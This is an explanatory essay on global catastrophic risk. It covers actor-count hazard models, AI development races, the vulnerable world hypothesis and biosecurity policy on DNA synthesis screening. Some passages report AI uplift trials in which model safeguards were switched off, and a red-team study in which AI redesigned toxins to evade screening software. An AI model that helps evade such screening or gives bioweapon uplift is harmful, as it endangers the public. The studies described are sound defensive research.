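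A lag of 14 and a half years was tolerable only because chlorine damages ozone slowly. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. He argued that if industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, an ozone hole would have existed everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

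## How risk analysts model the gap

Industry chose chlorine over bromine by luck. Researchers who study global catastrophes try to estimate such dangers before anyone knows the outcome.

The Russian futurist Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, divides the problem into dangerous technologies and dangerous actors, and sees prevention as keeping the two apart. That gets harder as technology becomes cheaper and more powerful, because more people can obtain it. Turchin also reports a suggestion that a society's wisdom, meaning its ability to foresee what new technologies will do, should grow faster than its technologies, which might make totalitarian control unnecessary.

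This is close to Nazaretyan's contrast between force and wisdom, but foresight is narrower than his idea of wisdom, since an aggressor can have plenty of foresight. Most of the models do not use his term. They replace his undefined quantities with the number of capable actors and the probability that each will cause a disaster.

### A fixed number of capable actors

The simplest model comes from the physician John Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the Lifetime of Technical Civilizations* (2017). Suppose that n actors could each destroy civilisation, and that each has a probability p of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does it in one year is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over t years, the chance of catastrophe is

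P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

The exponent nt is the number of actor-years, so ten actors over five years make 50. If each of 100 actors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent after about a century and 95 per cent after about 3,000 years.

Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He used publication records in medical research to gauge how many people might acquire the necessary skills, and estimated that a civilisation like ours would typically survive for decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, give his range as hundreds to a thousand years. Either way, the expected lifetime is at most about 1/(np), so a tenfold error in p changes it tenfold, and nobody has measured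 p because the event has never happened.

The model also treats everyone as equally dangerous. A thousand people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe pose about the same total risk as 999 harmless people and one with a 1 in 100 chance. But a government could deal with the second group by finding and stopping one person, whereas in the first it would have to make everyone slightly less dangerous.

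### When the number of actors grows

Shovelain and Turchin object that n will not stay fixed, because falling prices let more people obtain dangerous tools. In their unfinished draft, n grows exponentially from one actor while p stays at 1 in 100,000. They calculate that the chance of catastrophe is 1.4 per cent at year 10 and 98.7 per cent at year 20. They conclude that the risk would go from negligible to overwhelming within a "dangerous decade", which might begin as early as the 2020s.

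The calculation contains two mistakes. The draft computes actor-years by multiplying the final number of actors by the total time elapsed, which treats everyone who has the technology at year 20 as if they had had it from the start. If a shop employed one person in its first year and ten in its second, this method would give 20 years of work instead of 11. The draft also prints a correct formula, which multiplies the survival probabilities year by year, next to the shortcut, along with the question of why the shortcut would not do.

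The other mistake is in the growth rate. The draft describes the number of actors as doubling every two years, but its formula uses e⁰·⁵ᵗ, which multiplies the number by about 2.7 every two years. Over 20 years, that produces 22,000 actors instead of 1,024.

The table compares the draft's results with corrected ones. The middle column corrects only the sum of actor-years, and the last column also corrects the growth rate.

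| Year | Shovelain and Turchin | Actor-years added up | Added up, with true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 14 | 14% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 37% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 18 | 76% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 36% | 2.9% |
| 22 | over 99.9% | 70% | 5.7% |
| 26 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 21% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 33 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

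With both corrections, the chance at year 20 is about 3 per cent, and it doesn't reach 95 per cent until shortly after year 33. The rise is still steep, with most of the risk falling within about ten years, but it comes later. The date also depends on the starting number of actors, which Shovelain and Turchin chose for illustration. If 100 actors have the technology at the beginning, the chance reaches 95 per cent around year 20 even with both corrections.

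The risk keeps rising only if the number of capable actors keeps doubling, which takes it above 90,000 by year 33. If the number stops growing at 1,024 in year 20, perhaps because the technology still takes rare skills, the risk settles at about 1 per cent a year. The cumulative chance still reaches 95 per cent, but not until around year 310, which gives institutions three centuries to respond.

Another version of the model makes the technology itself more dangerous each year. According to the draft, catastrophe then becomes almost inevitable within a single two-year doubling. This result deserves little weight because, before the end of the third year, the formula gives each actor a more than 100 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The draft includes a note on whether the formula should prevent this.

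In their draft, Shovelain and Turchin say that smaller disasters may come first. They cite an estimate that these are two or three times as likely as larger ones, and suggest that one might halt technological growth before anything worse becomes possible. Nazaretyan would recognise the idea that a limited crisis can save a society from a greater one, though here the society is saved by losing its technology and need not become wiser. But if the number of actors grows fast enough, many small disasters might happen at once and add up to a global one.

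### Adding restraint to the model

Neither model has a separate term for restraint, but it is easy to see where it belongs. Risk analysts call the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, the hazard rate. When the risk is small, the annual hazard rate is roughly

hazard ≈ n × p

The price and difficulty of a technology largely determine n. Restraint lowers p, and pressure to deploy raises it. Some restraints, such as a licensing system that keeps a technology in few hands, lower n instead. The gap widens when n grows faster than p falls.

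If n doubles every two years, p has to fall by about 29 per cent a year to keep the hazard steady, or about a thousandfold over 20 years. The murder rate in Western Europe took roughly five centuries to fall by a factor of 20 to 40. Gentler habits alone are therefore very unlikely to keep up with a technology that spreads this quickly. Technical safeguards and limits on access can work faster, as the limits on CFC producers did.

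This condition is easier to test than Nazaretyan's equation because both quantities have units. An analyst can often estimate n from prices, sales and training. Estimating p is much harder, but engineers can look at near misses and at how often safeguards fail.

The two quantities can also affect each other. In New Zealand, p seems to have fallen as muskets spread, because every potential victim could shoot back. But the threat of retaliation only works on attackers who can be identified and have something to lose, so it is unlikely to deter someone who is anonymous or wants to die.

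A gap between technology and restraint can eventually be fatal even if it has stopped widening. A constant 0.1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe adds up to a 63 per cent chance within 1,000 years. If the annual risk starts at 0.1 per cent but halves every 50 years, the total chance over all future time is only about 7 per cent. To survive for very long, a society therefore needs restraint to keep catching up with capability.

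### One optimist among many

People can cause disasters without meaning any harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some irreversible step alone. Each member judges independently whether the step would be beneficial. If it would be harmful, the group is safe only if no member mistakenly thinks it beneficial.

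Suppose 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each government studies the question carefully and has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With five countries it would be 23 per cent. This is Sotos's formula again, applied to a single year and to honest error instead of malice. More altruism would not help, because the governments already mean well.

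Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep results on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's side soon gave up and published too. Joliot had respectable reasons, including a belief in open science, but one group's decision to publish was enough to end the secrecy.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by acting only if most of the others agree. If the 20 governments voted and their errors were independent, the chance of a majority for the mistaken policy would be less than one in a billion. But governments read the same studies and hire advisers from the same universities, so their errors are seldom independent and a vote would protect them much less. Deference also does harm when the lone dissenter is right. A rule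 against ever acting alone would stop some useful warnings, such as a scientist telling the public about a cover-up.

### Racing to finish first

The 20 governments gain nothing by acting first, but real actors often do. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure this creates. The paper is about developers of artificial intelligence (AI), but its mathematics would fit any contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and caution slows competitors down.

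In one version, each team draws a random skill level between 0 and 1, then chooses a caution level in the same range. Its speed is its skill minus its caution, and the fastest team wins. If the winner's caution is 0.3, the technology has a 30 per cent chance of working safely and a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. The model also includes enmity, or how much each team minds a rival's victory. At full enmity, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as the disaster.

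Suppose the leading team has a skill of 0.8, its closest rival has 0.5, both know it, and enmity is total. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if its caution is at most 0.3, the size of its lead. If it were more careful, the rival could overtake it by abandoning nearly all caution, and would do so because it would prefer a small chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. If enmity were half as strong, the same lead would allow a caution of 0.6.

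More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader's advantage shrinks. With two teams the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. With five teams the average lead is a sixth, and the chance rises to 83 per cent. But a larger field can be safer when enmity is low and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is likely to be more skilled and can be more cautious and still win.

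More surprisingly, if no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five, both lower than when everyone's skill is public. A team that knows it is slightly ahead or behind can see just how much caution it must give up to win.

In the model, information about a rival's progress can make a race worse. Nuclear arms inspections made both sides safer because they checked whether each side kept to an agreed limit. The model contains no agreement to check, so it leaves out information about compliance, which makes it possible to stop racing. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an inspector who counts missiles also learns how far the other side has got.

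The model includes no government that could punish recklessness and no chance for the teams to merge. It also assumes that developers understand the danger and respond to it rationally. It would predict that the Manhattan Project's leaders became more cautious when they learned that Germany was far behind, but they did not. The percentages are therefore no guide to any actual race. The model does, however, explain how teams can end up with very little safety even though they all prefer it.

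### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom brought several of these problems together in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

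Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from sand, glass and metal. Governments might have tried to ban the materials or suppress the physics, but with so many people able to destroy a city, some would have done it.

Bostrom attributes the danger to the "semi-anarchic default condition" of the present world. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No world authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Easy nukes are dangerous because policing is weak, while other black balls would be dangerous because global governance is weak. A weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first might drive two governments into a war neither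 wanted, and a profitable pollutant might do great damage even if each of its millions of users contributed very little.

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively and strengthening global governance. He doubts that the first two could do enough. Changing motives would have to work on nearly everyone. If a million people could make an easy nuke and each had a one in a million chance of using it in a given year, the world could expect about one attack a year. Reducing that to one in a thousand years would require preventing 99.9 per cent of attempts, far more than ordinary policing prevents.

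Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers screen the recordings and alert officers, who can intervene within minutes. He argues that a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make might have no better option, and that governments may want to be able to set up such a system quickly. He does not recommend building it now, and he acknowledges that it could entrench a tyranny.

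The most serious objection is the danger of concentrated power. A system that could stop every would-be bomber could also stop every opposition party, and nobody could restrain whoever controlled it. In the terms of the earlier models, the panopticon reduces the number of capable actors, n, from many to one, but p for that one actor may be high. If surveillance removed a 0.1 per cent annual risk of devastation but created a 0.5 per cent annual risk of permanent tyranny, most people would be worse off.

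Turchin faces the same difficulty. He calls a totalitarian world government the least appealing solution and thinks it would be prone to unlimited corruption and catastrophic mistakes. Yet he concludes that nearly every plan for preventing catastrophe leads to some system of global surveillance run with AI, because any territory left out would become a haven for dangerous work. He thinks powerful AI would be the best tool for controlling the risks but is also the greatest of them. He also discusses a gentler alternative, in which citizens openly monitor one another, but this would do little to stop anyone determined to keep a secret.

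Another objection is that the urn metaphor suggests a technology's colour is fixed before anyone draws it, when the danger often depends on institutions and on what else people have invented. CFCs looked white for 44 years and then turned out to be very dark grey. Governments later ended nearly all use of CFCs, although people still know how to make them. Bostrom's claim that people cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they can't uninvent anything, is therefore true of knowledge but not necessarily of use. The urn also makes research look like a blind draw, although funders choose which fields to support and can often see roughly what those fields might produce.

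None of this refutes the hypothesis, which requires only that some attainable technology would be fatal under present institutions. Nor does past survival, because the earlier balls may all have been white or grey. But nobody can infer the chance of a black ball by counting the balls already drawn. The hypothesis is best read as a warning about a possible weakness in the world's institutions, and the strength of the case for surveillance depends on evidence about particular technologies.

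In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. Its followers define such a risk by the huge future value that a catastrophe would destroy. Cremer and Kemp object that this definition is based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics that most people do not share. They also find the approach undemocratic, because it suits elites who contribute to the danger. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from any one group's ideas about what makes the future valuable.

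The criticism matters a great deal for the remedies but does not affect the arithmetic, since 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ does not depend on anyone's values. An analyst who counts trillions of future lives can justify almost any loss of freedom now for a tiny reduction in risk, while someone who gives more weight to living people's rights will often conclude the opposite. Bostrom's remedy would apply to everybody, so it is reasonable to ask that more than a few philosophers weigh that trade-off.

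### Whether faster progress can be safer

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that even if technology creates the danger, speeding up its development can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. That chance can fall even while the annual risk rises.

Part of their reasoning is about how long the danger lasts. Suppose a society has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, before it reaches a safer one. If the passage takes 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the chance falls to 22 per cent. Stopping in the middle would be the worst choice, because the society would face the same yearly risk indefinitely.

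The other part is about wealth. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and value their lives more, so they should be willing to give up a growing share of their income for safety. Under good policy, the hazard may rise at first and then fall, as air pollution often has in industrialising countries. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

Moving faster helps if the hazard depends only on which technologies exist, but it may not help at all if the hazard comes from introducing new ones. In the example, suppose that moving twice as fast also doubles the annual hazard to 1 per cent. The chance of catastrophe over 50 years is then again 39 per cent, so the extra speed brings no benefit. If the hazard triples, the chance rises to 53 per cent.

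The time it takes to restrain a technology often depends little on the pace of invention, because diplomats have to negotiate, legislatures have to vote and inspectors need training. If CFC production had grown twice as fast while the treaty still took 14 and a half years, much more chlorine would have reached the stratosphere before the first limits applied. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds to the danger. The history of poison gas and nuclear weapons suggests that serious policy failures are common, so these exceptions may matter more than the general result.

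*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that speeds up science by the equivalent of one year, in a world where some future discoveries make catastrophe more likely. The programme reduces the total risk of extinction only if it also cuts the annual risk by about 2 per cent of its level, but the paper's illustration assumes a cut of just 0.26 per cent.

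The inputs are also very uncertain. The paper uses two estimates of the annual extinction risk: 0.00016 per cent from superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events, and 0.00385 per cent, 24 times as high, from experts in the relevant fields. Over a century, these amount to risks of about 0.02 and 0.4 per cent.

Even if growth raises the risk, people might accept some risk to become richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept if advanced AI sped up economic growth and the risk rose with consumption. The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, while at 2, the next doubling is worth as much as all later growth combined.

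When risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, no matter how much faster the economy would grow. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and will accept more risk in exchange for faster growth. Many economists' estimates of risk aversion are above 1, which favours caution. But a company or government developing the technology may receive much of the benefit while the whole world bears the risk, so it may go ahead where a benevolent planner would refuse.

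### Choosing which technology comes first

In the growth models, all technology mostly speeds up or slows down together. Differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, would instead change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. It is one of the few ideas on Turchin's list that needs no global system of control.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a new weapon creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until someone invents a defence. If the defence comes 20 years after the weapon, the total risk is 18 per cent. If extra funding shortens the delay to five years, the total risk falls to 5 per cent, without requiring anyone to give up the weapon or trust a rival to do so.

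In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three ways a technology can reduce the danger from another. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as coded locks did for American nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies protect the potential victims, as gas masks did in the First World War. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for CFCs did for the ozone layer. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related case for accelerating defences that people can use without a central authority, partly because he fears the kind of power that Bostrom's panopticon would create.

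A good lock lowers the hazard rate by lowering p, and a good mask reduces the harm when restraint fails. A substitute can remove the reason for having the dangerous technology.

Funders still have to know which technologies are protective, but a technology's effects are hardest to predict when it is easiest to steer (Collingridge's dilemma). A technology that protects one side can also threaten the other. A gas mask saves a soldier under gas attack, but it also lets an attacker advance through his own gas. A missile shield might tempt its owner to strike first or frighten a rival into building more missiles.

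Protective technologies are also often harder to sell than dangerous ones, because their benefits go partly to people who have not bought them. Governments that want them to arrive first will probably have to fund them directly or require their use, and would have to start before the danger is obvious to voters.

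## Engineered pathogens and mail-order DNA

Biologists have at least once acted before a danger was obvious. In 1974 they paused some experiments because nobody knew whether the work was safe, and within two years the government made safety precautions a condition of funding. This narrowed the gap between the technology and the institutions that restrain it, but the gap has since widened again. The Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme, and customers can now order online the kind of DNA that once took a skilled team months to make.

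### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from two organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium common in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of recombinant work until they could assess the hazards together. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

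The scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. They agreed that most work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. These precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. In the published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers still advised against a few experiments as too dangerous to try at the time.

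The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the scientists' agreement as their model. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

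The rules held partly because the field was small. A few hundred laboratories had the skills, their leaders knew one another, and the NIH paid for much of the American work. Commercial pressure was also weak, since Genentech, the first company founded to sell products of recombinant DNA, was only two months old when the guidelines came out. Scientists gave up little, because the pause lasted months and most could then resume their work with better precautions.

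It is harder to say what the restraint prevented. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. The organisers had also left biological weapons off the agenda, so Asilomar did not address the threat from hostile governments.

### A treaty without inspectors

Governments had their own agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its parties promise never to develop, make or keep biological agents in types or quantities that they can't justify for peaceful purposes. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969.

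The Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet negotiators had long refused inspections on their territory, and Western governments did not insist, partly because they thought germs made poor weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made drugs and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that investigators later mapped the victims' locations and found that they lay in a line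 downwind of a military plant.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after it had gone on for most of two decades. Some Soviet officials later recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that assumption, though a government that wanted a secret advantage would probably have found another reason to cheat.

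Negotiators worked for six years on a verification system before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing companies' trade secrets. The objection was self-serving but had some basis. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile of chemical weapons, but a biological weapons programme can destroy its germs before a visit and grow new ones afterwards in equipment that also makes vaccines.

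### What cheap DNA does to the number of capable actors

Biopreparat needed a superpower's budget. Many warnings about engineered pathogens are based on the claim that prices have since collapsed, and the evidence is usually two price curves.

The cost of reading DNA has fallen much further than the cost of writing it, which means making it to order from a typed sequence. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, roughly a 180,000-fold drop. The biologist Rob Carlson estimates that a synthetic gene cost around $10 per letter in 2000 and around 10 cents by the late 2010s, and that the price has fallen more slowly since.

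The cost of reading DNA has fallen more dramatically than the cost of writing it, but cheap reading is mostly protective. It let Chinese scientists publish the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. Cheap writing matters more for misuse, because someone who can order a gene doesn't have to obtain the organism it came from. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, so locking up samples of dangerous viruses was no longer enough to prevent their misuse.

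Neither curve measures the number of capable actors. Suppose a research project needs $200,000 of salaries and equipment and $20,000 of DNA. If DNA becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 9 per cent, so few more people can afford the project. In the risk analysts' models, a lower price increases the number of actors only if price was keeping people out. However, this calculation can understate the change, because a laboratory that buys a gene no longer needs a skilled person to spend months assembling it.

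### Whether skill is still a barrier

The usual reply to alarm about prices is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire at the bench and can't easily write down. The virologist Michael Imperiale makes this argument in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that making a virus "is not as simple as introducing a DNA or RNA molecule into cells".

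The short record of attacks supports this view. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried for years to make biological weapons and apparently killed nobody with them. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades, but he died before a trial.

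In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that relying on lab inexperience is a weak security strategy because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. People learn these skills every year in ordinary degree courses, so inexperience is a much weaker barrier to an outsider willing to take the time to learn than to one in a hurry.

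Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could weaken the barrier by providing help that would otherwise come from an experienced colleague. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one common in gene therapy. Participants were trained only in safety and how to use AI models. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with some of their safeguards switched off.

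Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In growing cells, 69 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through most procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

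So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users. That is a much stronger result than earlier laboratory trials could give. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The control group's result deserves more attention than it has had, because one novice in 15 completed the core tasks without a teacher or AI. Lack of experience clearly doesn't stop everyone, but these novices had a good laboratory and harmless materials, so their success rate is not an estimate of how many people could make a weapon.

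Work at a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. On one virology test, Hindustan Times reports averages of 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices with AI, and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone.

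One explanation for the two studies' different results is that AI supplies knowledge but not manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in the transcripts from the laboratory trial. The models had often given wrong advice, including recommending the wrong materials, while a 2026 model got the same points right. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. Measuring how much better advice helps would require a new trial with current models.

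Machines may also replace some of the manual lab work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI model to an automated laboratory, which people still had to keep running. The system tested over 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram.

### Checking the orders

Someone who designs a sequence on a computer still has to turn it into DNA. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist suppliers, so these companies can check orders for dangerous sequences, much as governments could regulate millions of refrigerators through the few companies that made CFCs.

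Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, describes how companies screen DNA orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many matches come from legitimate orders, since vaccine researchers need pieces of dangerous viruses.

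Leading suppliers adopted a common screening procedure in 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. But screening costs money and delays orders, and Gammack points out that a company that skips it may win the customer. The pressure to deploy here comes from ordinary price competition, which puts careful firms at a disadvantage.

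In April 2024 the White House science office told researchers with federal life-science grants to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Before the requirement had much time to work, an executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening after that order as uncertain. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

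The new policy is stronger than the old one, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software and try to get forbidden orders past suppliers. Previously, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. They must now verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

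The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, some 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. Even then it will apply only to people who take federal money, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has its own bill. That June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leading American DNA makers signed an open letter asking for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*). NTI hopes Congress will pass a combined bill early in its next session.

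Other countries are no further ahead. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers are in China, and calls for adding screening to the agenda of the two governments' AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees trade as a quicker route. Foreign suppliers would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers, whatever their own governments do. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, but it would not affect suppliers willing to give up the American market.

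The funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those did it well, a malicious buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting an order through. The targets therefore also include keeping buyers uncertain about which suppliers are lax.

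Screening software needs constant repair. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening programs no longer recognised them. The team worked only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful. They warned the software makers, and most of the programs had been patched by the time the paper appeared. The patched versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

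The response was fast, but it depended on friendly people finding the weakness. The episode also exposed the limits of matching orders against a list. A regulator would prefer software that recognises what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, but that is much harder to specify. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) complained in October that a federal standard based on function was about to take effect without the guidance companies needed to apply it. NIST is now responsible for writing the standards, if Congress provides the money.

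### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Screening is meant to guard against dangerous customers. Since 2011 biologists have also argued about gain-of-function research, in which respectable laboratories make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

That year Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each produced a form of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. American advisers first asked journals to leave out the details, then relented, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year, with Asilomar in mind, but this time the participants never agreed on what the danger was.

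Supporters argue that the experiments help health agencies recognise threatening viruses and prepare vaccines. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic, replies in *More tedium to call out* that the research has never predicted a pandemic and that nobody has published a proper comparison of its risks and benefits. The second claim is too strong, because the US government commissioned an assessment of more than a thousand pages, which appeared in 2016. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier took his own laboratory's precautions into account and put the risk at less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, so they have done little to settle the argument.

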